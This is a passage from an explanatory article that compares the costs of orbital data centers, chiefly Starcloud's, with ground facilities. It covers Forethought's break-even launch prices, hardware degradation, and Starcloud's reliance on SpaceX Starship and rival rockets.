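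But the satellite lasts about five years, and Forethought spreads the construction cost of a ground data center over 20, so five years of ground infrastructure costs only $3 million to $3.75 million per megawatt. Electricity at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, Johnston's figure for the ground, adds $3.5 million, bringing the ground total to $6.5 million to $7.3 million. Subtracting $5 million for the satellite leaves only about $1.5 million to $2.3 million to launch 15 tons, or between $100 and $150 per kilogram.

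This estimate is rough, and it is close to Forethought's $100 partly by luck, because the two calculations use different inputs. If the ground equipment lasted only 10 years, the break-even price would rise to between $300 and $400. The satellites' weight matters just as much. In its slower scenario for the growth of orbital computing, Forethought assumes heavier satellites, with about 3.7 megawatts per Starship instead of Johnston's 10. Those satellites would break even only at around $35 to $55 per kilogram.

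Starcloud-1 can't narrow down any of these numbers. For the infrastructure to cost less than $5 million per megawatt, one Starcloud-3 satellite without its chips has to cost less than $1 million, or about $330 per kilogram. Starcloud-1 cost between $33,000 and $50,000 per kilogram. That figure includes launch and development, and a prototype costs far more than a mass-produced satellite, but Starcloud still has to cut the cost by a factor of about 100.

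Johnston told Sequoia Capital that energy would eventually cost "much lower than half a cent" per kilowatt-hour, including launch, which is a stronger claim than the design supports. Over five years, one megawatt of continuous power is 43.8 million kilowatt-hours, which would cost $219,000 at half a cent each. Launching 15 tons for that amount would require a price below $15 per kilogram, even if the satellite itself were free. Forethought puts the practical minimum for Starship at $10 to $13 per kilogram. The claim could be closer to the truth if Johnston is counting only the solar panels.

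The dispute also covers repairs. Technicians replace broken chips on the ground, but Starcloud doesn't plan to do this in orbit for at least the first few generations. It will rely on spare parts and software that works around failures. Forethought assumes an orbital data center loses 9 percent of its computing capacity each year, which leaves about 62 percent after five years. To make up for this, an operator would have to buy and launch roughly 40 percent more non-chip hardware. A flight with one H100 can't establish whether the 9 percent assumption is too high or too low.

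Johnston's best argument may be speed. He says permits alone for a new 100-megawatt energy project in North America can take five to ten years. AI companies might pay more for computing power they can have sooner, but they can also get around the wait on the ground by building their own gas turbines, solar panels and batteries. Forethought does not think energy will stop them from expanding. In June 2026, Masayoshi Son, head of the investment company SoftBank, dismissed space data centers as a bet on the AI race rather than a business.

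Johnston acknowledged to Sequoia Capital that if launch costs don't come down, "we're, like, a terrible business". He also said that critics sometimes base their calculations on Falcon 9 prices.

### Dependence on SpaceX

Starship could bring costs down that far if SpaceX can reuse it often enough. Forethought estimates what a launch costs SpaceX as follows:

cost per kilogram = (booster cost / booster flights + ship cost / ship flights + operations) / payload

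Forethought assumes that Starship's booster, the lower stage, costs $60 million and that the ship, the upper stage, costs $30 million. If each flies 10 times and operations cost $5 million per launch, a flight costs $14 million, or about $93 per kilogram with a payload of 150 tons. With 25 flights each and cheaper operations, the cost falls to about $51 per kilogram. If SpaceX threw Starship away after one flight, the cost would be about $475 per kilogram.

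Even the disposable version is slightly below Johnston's $500. But these figures are SpaceX's own costs, and without a serious competitor it could charge Starcloud several times as much. As of August 2026, SpaceX had not yet flown the same upper stage twice, and Elon Musk expected the first attempt around the end of the year or in early 2027.

SpaceX also wants to use those launches for its own data centers. On November 25, 2026, the US government authorized it to launch up to one million satellites for this purpose, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). Johnston acknowledges that SpaceX will have lower costs than Starcloud because it owns the rockets. But he argues that SpaceX will mainly run its own AI models, while Google, Microsoft and others will want a supplier that isn't also a rival. He points out that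 SpaceX has launched satellites for Starlink's direct competitors.

At least one of those potential customers, Google, has ordered a launch for its own satellites on Blue Origin's New Glenn, as Jewett (2026) reported in *Google Orders Heavy-Lift Launch for Project Suncatcher from Blue Origin*. In early 2026, Johnston told Sequoia Capital that Google was not "moving particularly aggressively" because it was only paying Planet Labs for a demonstration in 2027. That demonstration launched in October 2026, before Starcloud-2.

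Booking a rocket may be hard at any price, and part of the August funding is for reserving future launches. SpaceX plans to retire the Falcon 9 in 2028, and Johnston said that having no SpaceX launches in 2029 would be "challenging for us". There are few alternatives. Rocket Lab's Neutron might not make its first flight in 2026, according to Spaceflight Now's *Window for 2026 launch debut of Rocket Lab's Neutron rocket 'is narrowing'* (2026). Blue Origin's New Glenn exploded earlier in the year. Spaceflight Now reported on August 6 that the company had traced the explosion to an engine problem, although The Next Web wrote later that month that Blue Origin still didn't know the cause.

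Another startup, Cowboy Space, is building its own rocket to launch 20,000 data-center satellites. *Cowboy Space unveils 'Big Iron' rocket to launch 20,000 AI data centers* (Wall, 2026) gives late 2028 as the target for the rocket's first flight. New rockets often fly years late, so Big Iron is unlikely to help Starcloud in 2029.

If Starship is two or three years late, Johnston plans to keep launching satellites like Starcloud-2 and selling their computing time at high prices to military customers and operators of imaging satellites. That business would not need cheap launches and is the closest to what Starcloud-1 has done. It could keep the company going, but it would not show that computing in orbit can compete with ordinary data centers.
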